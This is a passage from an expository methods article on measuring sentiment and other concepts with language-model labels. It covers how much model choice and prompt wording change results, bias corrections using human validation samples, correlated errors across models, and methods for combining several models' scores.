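These ranges are very large compared with the average one-day return in the sample, which was 0.045. Some of the signs are also odd. Going by the one-day medians, shares seem to fall after good news and rise after bad news. Over 5 and 10 days, the median for good news is positive but still lower than the median for bad news.

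The likely explanation is that the regressions also include the magnitude the model assigned to the news, and the product of label and magnitude. The coefficient in the table therefore compares positive and neutral headlines of magnitude zero, and hardly any positive headlines will have that magnitude. If the coefficient on "positive" is −0.5 and the coefficient on the product is 0.2, a positive headline of magnitude 5 goes with a return 0.5 higher than a neutral headline of the same magnitude. Models that use the magnitude scale differently will have very different coefficients at zero, even if they agree about typical headlines. The table is good evidence that a reported coefficient can depend on the model and prompt, but it probably overstates how much the models disagree about good and bad news.

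Ludwig and colleagues' second test doesn't have this problem. Four of the models labelled the policy topic of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and the researchers related the topics to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's voting record and the chamber where the bill began. They list 15 pairs of topic and covariate. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included both clearly positive and clearly negative coefficients for only one pair, government operations bills and Democratic sponsors (−0.014 to 0.003). The size of the coefficients was much less stable than their sign. For health bills and the Senate, the range was from 0.001 to 0.012.

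### Wrong conclusions by accident and by design

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such differences change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance, tone and ideology, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "group A has more texts with this label than group B", once with human labels and once with each model's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

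| Labels from | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 31.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random guessing | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. It falls as models get larger, almost entirely because larger models miss fewer true effects. The smallest and largest Llama models had nearly the same false positive rate. Perfect labels would have produced no false positives, because both sets of labels cover the same texts.

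Even when a model detected a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. High accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations had a 50% risk of one despite scoring 93% on F1, a common accuracy measure.

These percentages need careful interpretation. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a wrong conclusion, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. About half of the hypotheses also compare texts with and without a certain keyword, and a model's errors are especially likely to depend on the words in a text. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the task was easier than it would be in practice.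 All 18 models have newer successors, and the gains from size were levelling off among the larger models.

A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by trying different combinations of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Having around 90 combinations to choose from makes this easier, but with only the seven best models the first two figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%. A reader who sees only the final choice cannot tell that the researcher tried others.

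Baumann and colleagues also conclude that prompt design hardly matters, because it accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. But their statistical model explains only 15% of the variation, and its only measures of a prompt are whether it includes examples and how detailed it is. The effect of a particular wording would therefore be part of the unexplained 85%.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, take a much more favourable view. They tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had labelled, and found its labels "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators" and not dependent on the exact prompting strategy. OpenAI, where Asirvatham works, supported the research. Their findings don't necessarily contradict those of Baumann and colleagues, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still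 make mistakes that correlate with the covariate in a regression.

### Correcting the estimate with a validation sample

The error coefficient $\lambda$ is easy to estimate if the researcher has trusted labels for some of the texts. In Ludwig and colleagues' procedure, these texts form a validation sample, which must be a random subset of the full set. The researcher subtracts the human label from the model's label for each text in the sample and regresses the difference on the covariate. The resulting coefficient estimates $\lambda$, and the researcher subtracts it from the plug-in estimate.

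Suppose a model's scores are 0.30 higher on average for news about large companies than for news about small ones. In the validation sample, the model scores news about large companies 0.10 too high relative to news about small ones. The corrected gap is

$$0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$$

With a second model, the gap might be only 0.12 and the error coefficient −0.08. The corrected gap is also 0.20. After correction, every model and prompt gives the same answer apart from sampling noise, so researchers gain much less by searching for a combination that produces the result they want.

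The formula for this step in the December 2025 preprint (equation 14) has a plus sign, which would give 0.40 in the first example. The plus sign must be a misprint, because the accompanying text says to subtract, and the result that the plug-in coefficient equals $\beta + \lambda$ also requires subtraction.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on the congressional bills, whose topics trained annotators had already recorded. They drew 5,000 bills at random, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and calculated the coefficient with and without the correction. They did this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, covariate, model and prompt. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the coefficient that the human labels give for all 10,000 bills. The 5th percentile shows how well the method did in some of the worst combinations.

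| Labelling model | Plug-in, median | Plug-in, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0% | 38.1% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 63.7% | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6% | 58.9% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.9% | 38.7% | 93.0% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o's plug-in intervals were typically nearly as good as the corrected ones, but a researcher without human labels can't tell whether their case is typical. The corrected intervals fell slightly short of 95% coverage but never failed badly. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

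### What the model's labels add

A researcher who has 250 human labels could simply use those and ignore the model. The correction is worthwhile if the model's errors vary less than sentiment itself. Take the simplest estimate, an average. Suppose true sentiment has a variance of 1, the model's independent errors have a variance of 0.25, and there are 4,750 texts without human labels. The corrected average then has a variance of

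$$\frac{1.25}{4750} + \frac{0.25}{250} \approx 0.0013$$

compared with $1/250 = 0.004$ for the human labels alone. The 250 human readings do the work of almost 800. If the errors had a variance of 1.5 instead, the corrected average would be less precise than the human labels by themselves.

On the congressional bills, the corrected coefficients were more precise in every combination than those from human labels alone. However, Baumann and colleagues found that correction reduced false positives, in one version to the intended 5%, but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

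Part of the increase in missed effects comes from using valid confidence intervals, since biased estimates can be significant because of their bias. The size of the datasets probably matters too. Many of Baumann and colleagues' tasks have a few thousand texts or fewer, and their tests allowed people to label up to 70% of them, which leaves little for the model to add. A model could add much more for someone with 250 human labels and 100,000 headlines.

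The method of correction also makes a difference. The two best-known families of methods are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write both in the same form. For text $i$, let $h_i$ be the human label, $g_i$ a prediction of it, $\pi_i$ the probability that a person labels the text, and $S_i$ a variable that is 1 if a person did and 0 otherwise. The regression then uses

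$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - g_i)$$

Suppose people read 5% of the texts, and one text has a prediction of 0.8 but would get a human label of 1. The text keeps the value 0.8 nineteen times in twenty. A person reads it the other time, and the value becomes $0.8 + 20 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. The average over all twenty is exactly 1, which matches the human label. This works however bad the predictions are, although bad ones make the estimate noisier. Ludwig and colleagues' two regressions apply the same idea.

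The simplest form of prediction-powered inference uses the model's label as the prediction. Design-based supervised learning uses the human labels to learn how much weight to give the model's label. Wang and Li compared the two on 2,974 online comments, 300 of them with human labels, to estimate how hate speech differed between platforms. The typical error was 5.23 percentage points with human labels alone. With GPT-5.6 Luna's labels added, the first method raised the error to 5.99 and the second lowered it to 4.86.

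Keeping the model's probabilities for each category, instead of only its top label, reduced the error further in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The reduction was between 3% and 21% for the direct method and up to 4% for the learned one. The models wrote these probabilities as text, so a researcher could do the same with a hosted model that doesn't provide token probabilities. Without human labels, the probabilities helped in only five of the nine cases.

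Rare labels need a different sampling plan. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a dataset in which a label should apply to 13% of job postings, but the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings then includes only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction depends on those few. Negative news that a model labels neutral could cause the same problem. The solution is to sample more heavily from the texts the model is most likely to mislabel, and to account for this through $\pi_i$.

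Some researchers look for corrections that need no human labels. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) splits the source data at random, has the model score each part, and uses one score as an instrument for the other. In the attenuation example, this replaces the variance of the score with the covariance between two scores, and the slope becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)}$$

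If the two errors are independent, the result is $\beta$. With a reliability of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is only $0.67\beta$. Ludwig and colleagues reject approaches that assume independent errors, because different prompts use the same model and different models share training data. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) relax the assumption by allowing for shared errors that observable features of the text can explain. They acknowledge that methods without human labels require assumptions about the model's errors that methods with human labels don't.

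### Whether sentiment has a true value

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. That is reasonable for the topic of a bill, but people disagree more about sentiment. Researchers have three main ways of dealing with this disagreement.

One option is to define sentiment as whatever a particular model outputs under a particular prompt. The plug-in estimate is then correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues object that the concept would change whenever a provider releases a new model, and that nobody would know what to conclude if 60% of combinations of model and prompt gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one. Readers also care more about how the news was written or received than about GPT-4o. The definition is easier to defend when the model's output is the subject of the study, for example in research on what investors see when they ask a chatbot about a headline.

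Ludwig and colleagues prefer to trust an expert's careful reading, as in the first section. This seems workable for tone, since the text contains everything a careful reader needs. It is harder for the effect of news on a share price, which is the difference between the actual price and the price without the news. Nobody can observe the price without the news, so an expert's label is only another forecast. Experts also make mistakes, and an estimate corrected with their labels inherits those mistakes. In the survey answers described earlier, new annotators reviewed extreme disagreements between human and Qwen scores for fear and mostly sided with Qwen.

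Matching expert labels more closely may not settle what to measure. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, trained language models to recognise news about economic policy uncertainty, using more than 10,000 articles that human auditors had labelled. The best model found 82% of the relevant articles, compared with 45% for the usual keyword rule. But the well-known negative relationship between the uncertainty index and stock returns disappeared when the index was built using the language models.

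Hartley's explanation is that the two indices cover different kinds of news. The negative relationship came mainly from articles with a negative tone and also depended on borderline articles that overlapped with war and geopolitics. Suppose one kind of article has an effect of −2 and another has none. An index with 70% of the first kind will show an effect of about −1.4, and one with 30% will show about −0.6, even if every article in both is correctly labelled. Researchers can use a validation sample to remove errors relative to a definition, but they still have to choose the definition.

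The third approach treats disagreement between people as part of what is being measured. If six readers split evenly over a tweet, as could easily happen with the Khayelitsha tweets, calling it "positive" or "negative" hides their disagreement. A researcher could instead measure the share of readers who would call it positive, which does have a true value. Wang and Li's results suggest that models can help with this. For news sentences that five people had labelled as factual, opinion or mixed, the models' probabilities were much closer to the split of votes than their top labels were. The more confident a model was that a sentence was factual or an opinion, the more annotators usually agreed with it. This pattern did not hold for "mixed", which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a neutral category.

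*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares annotations from 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among the trained coders and the more capable models. The researchers developed bounds for the remaining ambiguity that don't require a single true label. As a simple illustration, suppose two companies each have 100 headlines, 10 of them disputed, and readers agree that 50 of company A's and 35 of company B's are positive. A's lead is between 5 points (50 against 45) and 25 points (60 against 35), so its coverage is more positive however the disputes are settled. With 20 disputed headlines for each company, the range would be −5 to 35, and the data couldn't show which company had more positive coverage.

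These bounds reflect the uncertainty, but they can be too wide to answer the question. For most studies of tone, a sensible compromise is to write a precise definition, have several people label the validation sample, and check whether the conclusion holds under different ways of resolving their disagreements.

### Validation in published work

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in all. Eight of those tasks, from six papers, had no reported validation, and five of the eight produced measurements for the paper's main study.

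The most common check, used for 39 tasks, was a comparison with another measurement of the same thing, usually human labels. The quality of these comparisons varied a great deal. Researchers often didn't report who the annotators were, and for six tasks they didn't report how well the annotators agreed. In one case they checked 50 of 68,000 posts. Fifty posts may be enough to spot a useless model, but they are far too few to correct an estimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the 50 posts divide evenly into two groups, the error coefficient has a margin of about ±0.17, which could easily be larger than the difference under study.

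For eight tasks, other researchers compared the model with a word list or another off-the-shelf tool. For six of those tasks, they hadn't checked that the tool itself worked on their texts. Scores from language models and the Loughran-McDonald list have a low correlation on earnings calls, which shows that such a comparison might reveal little.

For 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers named the concept with a word or short phrase but didn't define it, and only 4 prompts had detailed rules about what to include. Desai and colleagues argue that this leaves the model to define the concept. Few papers explained how they had extracted the labels from the model's replies, and it was often unclear what happened when a model refused to answer. If a model refuses more often on violent or sensitive news, dropping those texts will make the coverage seem more positive than it was.

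The eight journals cover political science, sociology, psychology and behavioural science, so practice in finance may differ. Published advice on labelling with language models isn't much stricter. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that test models as annotators or give guidance on using them. Of the 85 that recommended using models this way, 48 didn't address validation, and only a handful of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in a later analysis.

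## What averaging several models can and cannot fix

Researchers who have no validation sample often average the scores of several labelling models and hope that the errors cancel. Adding models helps little if the scores vary mainly with the prompt. If they vary mainly with the model, there is little benefit in adding headlines.

### Finding where the variance lies

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits a score into an overall average plus separate effects of the text, the prompt and the model, their interactions, and random variation between runs. (The full version also includes temperature.) For an average over $N$ texts, $V$ prompts, $M$ models and $R$ runs, the variance is

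$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text×prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text×model}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt×model}}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}{NVM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

The model term is the variance of the models' levels. It is divided only by $M$, so adding texts does not reduce it. The text-by-model term includes both differences in responsiveness and text-specific disagreement.

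Messing applied this to a safety test in which three language models judged 141 chatbot answers. The choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and the model-by-text interaction for another 16.7%. Differences between answers within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. Prompt wording alone contributed under 0.5%, but its interaction with the model contributed 12.4%, so rewording the prompt changed the gaps between models much more than it changed their average.

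Using three models and three prompts would roughly halve the standard error compared with one of each, but would take nine times as many model calls. Using five prompts and eight runs with the same three models would reduce it by only another 5%, and would take 120 times as many calls as running one model once with one prompt.

The exact shares are uncertain because three models are too few to estimate precisely how much models vary in general. If levels follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from three models runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it.

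On a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, the models for 6.7% and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. The models were taking the test, so their share reflects differences in ability rather than judgement. The small prompt share also depends on Messing's decision to leave out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Many replies to that prompt were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

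Nobody seems to have run the full decomposition on sentiment. The nearest equivalent is Boustanifar and Mansouri's split of the earnings-call scores, described earlier. Of the variance in a single score, 74.0% was common to all the models, 9.9% came from differences in the models' average scores, and 16.1% was left over. They used one prompt and one run per model, so the remainder also includes random variation, and the prompt's contribution is unknown.

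The level share of 9.9% describes a single score, while Messing's percentages describe an average over the whole sample. When sentiment is averaged over all 1,946 calls, the common variance is divided by 1,946 but the level variance only by seven. Differences in level then make up about 97% of the uncertainty in that average, even though the models agreed more on sentiment than on any other measure.

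Differences in how high the models score calls overall don't affect how the calls are ranked. A ranking's reliability is the share of its variance that all the models have in common. For one model, it is $74.0/(74.0+16.1) = 0.82$. Averaging seven models divides the unshared variance, 16.1, by seven and raises the reliability to 0.97.

Whether differences in level between models count as error depends on what the researcher is claiming. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a 2026 tutorial on language-model ratings, recommends treating the models as fixed if the researcher is interested only in those models. The uncertainty from choosing the models then disappears, but the result applies only to them.

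### When more headlines don't help

Suppose a researcher wants the average sentiment of a month's news. Sentiment has a variance of 0.20 between headlines, and the models' levels have a variance of 0.010. With 2,000 headlines and one model, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{2000}+\frac{0.010}{1}} \approx 0.100$$

Doubling the number of headlines barely changes it. Using three independent models cuts it to

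$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{2000}+\frac{0.010}{3}} \approx 0.059$$

A researcher who ignored the choice of model would report a standard error of 0.010, a tenth of the true figure. With 4,000 headlines they would report 0.007, which would narrow the confidence interval without making the estimate more accurate.

Messing found this pattern in comparisons of chatbot answers, using the average over three models and five prompts as the target. With one judging model and one prompt, 95% confidence intervals had reasonable coverage for 100 comparisons, but for 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Because the target was not a human verdict, this test measures consistency between models and prompts.

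In a comparison between two companies, differences in level would cancel, so averaging would help only with errors that differ between the companies.

### Correlated errors

Labelling models are not independent. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them in similar ways. If every pair of models has an error correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ models are worth only

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

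independent ones. Six models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth $6/(1+5\times0.6) = 1.5$. However many models the researcher adds, the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.67 here. The table shows the standard error in the example with 2,000 headlines.

| Number of models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.082 |
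| No limit | 0.010 | 0.078 |

Comparing the models with one another doesn't reveal the errors they share. With a correlation of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.010, the models share 0.006 of that variance, and only the remaining 0.004 shows up as differences between them. A researcher who used only those differences to estimate the standard error for six models would report 0.028, about a third of the true 0.082. Measuring the shared part requires human labels or some other outside standard.

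*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models. According to the paper's regression for the first set, the rate was about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Replacing the weakest models in a panel with better ones may therefore make each score more accurate but leave less error for averaging to remove.

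The questions may explain part of this pattern. Accurate models get the easy ones right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

Kim and colleagues' third test is closer to sentiment scoring, because it had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had differences from the human rating that correlated at about 0.65. This figure overstates how similar the models' errors are, because any error in the human rating affects both differences. If the human errors were as large as the models' own, even models with independent errors would show a correlation of 0.5.

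Kohli (2026) reduced that problem in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by comparing models with the majority judgment of 100 people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because the sample included many items on which people were divided. But even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

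Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Kohli's test, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labels for online shops, found a clearer benefit from diversity, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Even so, its 21 set-ups together were worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

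These correlations describe errors on individual texts or questions. They don't measure how much of the models' error in level is shared, and that share may be more or less than 0.6.

The evidence on financial sentiment is older and harder to interpret. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2024) tested majority votes among GPT models, FinBERT and a classifier similar to FinBERT on Bloomberg headlines. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.51, and voting improved on that by at most 0.01. The researchers conclude that the models weren't independent.

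That is probably true, but the test can't establish it, because the labels came from the next day's market returns. For example, "Euro and Pound Gain on Hawkish Central Bank Policies" was labeled negative. Models that correctly read the headline as good news for the two currencies would all be marked wrong. If headlines contain little information about the next day's returns, averaging even completely different models will soon stop improving accuracy.

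### Ways of combining scores

A simple average gives every model the same weight, which works well if the models are about equally reliable. In Messing's chatbot comparisons, averaging five-point ratings over three models and five prompts raised agreement with individual human voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the models chose directly between two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

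An average can also be worse than its best member. Suppose one model's errors have a variance of 0.04 and another's 0.20. If the errors are independent, the average of the two models has an error variance of $(0.04+0.20)/4 = 0.06$, which is higher than the first model's. On one of Kohli's datasets, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best single model 84.2%. But a researcher needs human labels to find out which model is best.

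The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, tries to weight models by reliability without such labels. For each model $m$, it estimates a table $C^{(m)}$ of how often the model gives each label when the true label is positive, neutral or negative. It guesses the true labels, uses the guesses to estimate the tables, uses the tables to improve the guesses, and repeats this until the results settle. If $\pi_k$ is the overall share of texts with true label $k$, and model $m$ gave the label $\ell_m$, then

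$$P(k \mid \text{all labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m C^{(m)}_{k,\ell_m}$$

Suppose there are two equally common labels, and model A is right 90% of the time while models B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A answers negative and B and C answer positive, a majority vote gives positive. Dawid-Skene instead gives negative a weight of $0.9\times0.4\times0.4 = 0.144$ and positive a weight of $0.1\times0.6\times0.6 = 0.036$, so the probability of negative is 80%.

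Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the models' errors are independent once the true label is known. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models violate this assumption. This can also distort the reliability estimates, which come from agreement between the models. If B and C both tend to misread cautious company guidance as bad news, they will make the same mistakes, and the method may rate A as the unreliable one because it disagrees with them. In Kohli's main test, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than the 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

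The method also needs a lot of data for detailed scales. For a five-point scale, each model's table has 20 free numbers to estimate. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces this to five by using the order of the scale. One number measures how strongly the model's ratings depend on the true quality of the text, and the other four mark where the model moves from one point to the next. *AGORA* can therefore allow for generous or strict models and give less weight to noisy ones. Across three benchmarks, its scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those from the other methods, including simple averaging. But it also assumes that the models' errors are independent, so a mistake they share would still look like quality.

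A trained combiner learns from known outcomes how to use the models' answers. *Learning to Aggregate Zero-Shot LLM Agents for Corporate Disclosure Classification* (Kirtac, 2026) applied one to 18,420 US company disclosures. Three prompts asked about the likely share price reaction, one focusing on current performance, one on guidance about the future, and one on risk. A logistic regression then used the labels, confidence levels and pattern of agreement to predict whether the share price would rise the next day. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for rises and for falls, on the most recent 3,684 disclosures. Guessing gives 0.5.

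| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 0.561 |
| Majority vote | 0.573 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 0.584 |
| Trained combiner | 0.612 |

The combiner beat the majority vote by only 0.009 when all three labels matched, but by 0.045 when they split two to one. It may have learned, for example, that good results matter less when the guidance is poor.

Some of the gain may not come from combining answers. The other methods counted "neutral" as a prediction that the share wouldn't rise, while the regression could learn from past returns how to treat it. Training the same kind of regression on one prompt's label and confidence would show how much the other two prompts add. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using several models from the benefit of asking three different questions.

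Learned weights can be unstable too. Kohli tried weights that accounted for correlations between the models' errors. On one dataset, they closed about a fifth of the gap between the accuracy of majority voting and the accuracy predicted for independent models, but on another they did worse than majority voting. Kirtac's combiner learned from returns, so it is suited only to forecasting. A combiner for measuring tone would need human labels of tone, which a researcher could also use to correct the final estimate.

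### Agreement and validity

Suppose every model scores cautious guidance 0.2 too low because their training texts usually treat it as bad news. Adding models would make the average more stable, but it would still be 0.2 too low. The 0.97 reliability for earnings-call rankings has the same limitation, because anything the models have in common counts as signal, including shared mistakes.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested whether newer models agree more, by rescoring 250 calls with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models' sentiment scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for their predecessors. Their correlations with the Loughran-McDonald word count stayed at about 0.3, but that count is not a ground truth for tone.

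The study also had the models calculate the share of words that were specific items, such as names, dates and amounts. This measure does have a clear standard, because a program can count such items by rule. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61, and both moved closer to the rule-based count. Agreement and accuracy increased together in this case, but establishing that required the rule-based count.

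Using one language model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues graded several models against another model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grading model, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as mistakes whenever the grading model was wrong.

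### What an average hides

Averaging makes sense only if the models measure the same thing. If one model scores the tone of the Volkswagen headline at −0.8 and another scores its price effect at 0.6, the average of −0.1 looks neutral, although neither score was close to neutral.

Boustanifar and Mansouri give an example from their measure of political risk. In a Best Buy earnings call, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the political risk at 0.75 because of the tariffs, while Qwen's mentioned the same discussion but gave 0.00. An average of about 0.38 would suggest moderate risk, when the models disagreed about whether tariffs count as political risk. A clearer definition of political risk would help more here than adding a third model to the average.

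An average also loses information about how the models disagreed. Scores of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as scores of −0.8 and 1.0, but the second pair is more likely to come from a headline with mixed news. Kirtac's combiner did best relative to voting on texts where the models disagreed, and the spread of scores may help forecast returns. Researchers can keep this information by storing each model's score alongside the average.

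Models whose scores vary more have more influence on changes in an unadjusted average. On Bisharat and Hean's earnings releases, Mistral would have about twice the influence of Gemma. Standardising each model's scores before averaging would equalise their influence but remove the average level of sentiment, which the researcher may want to measure.

A change in the set of models can also look like a change in the news. If one of six models scores texts 0.30 higher than the average of the other five, retiring that model will lower the combined score by 0.05. A researcher who has stored each model's scores can recalculate the earlier averages with the remaining five models and remove the sudden drop.
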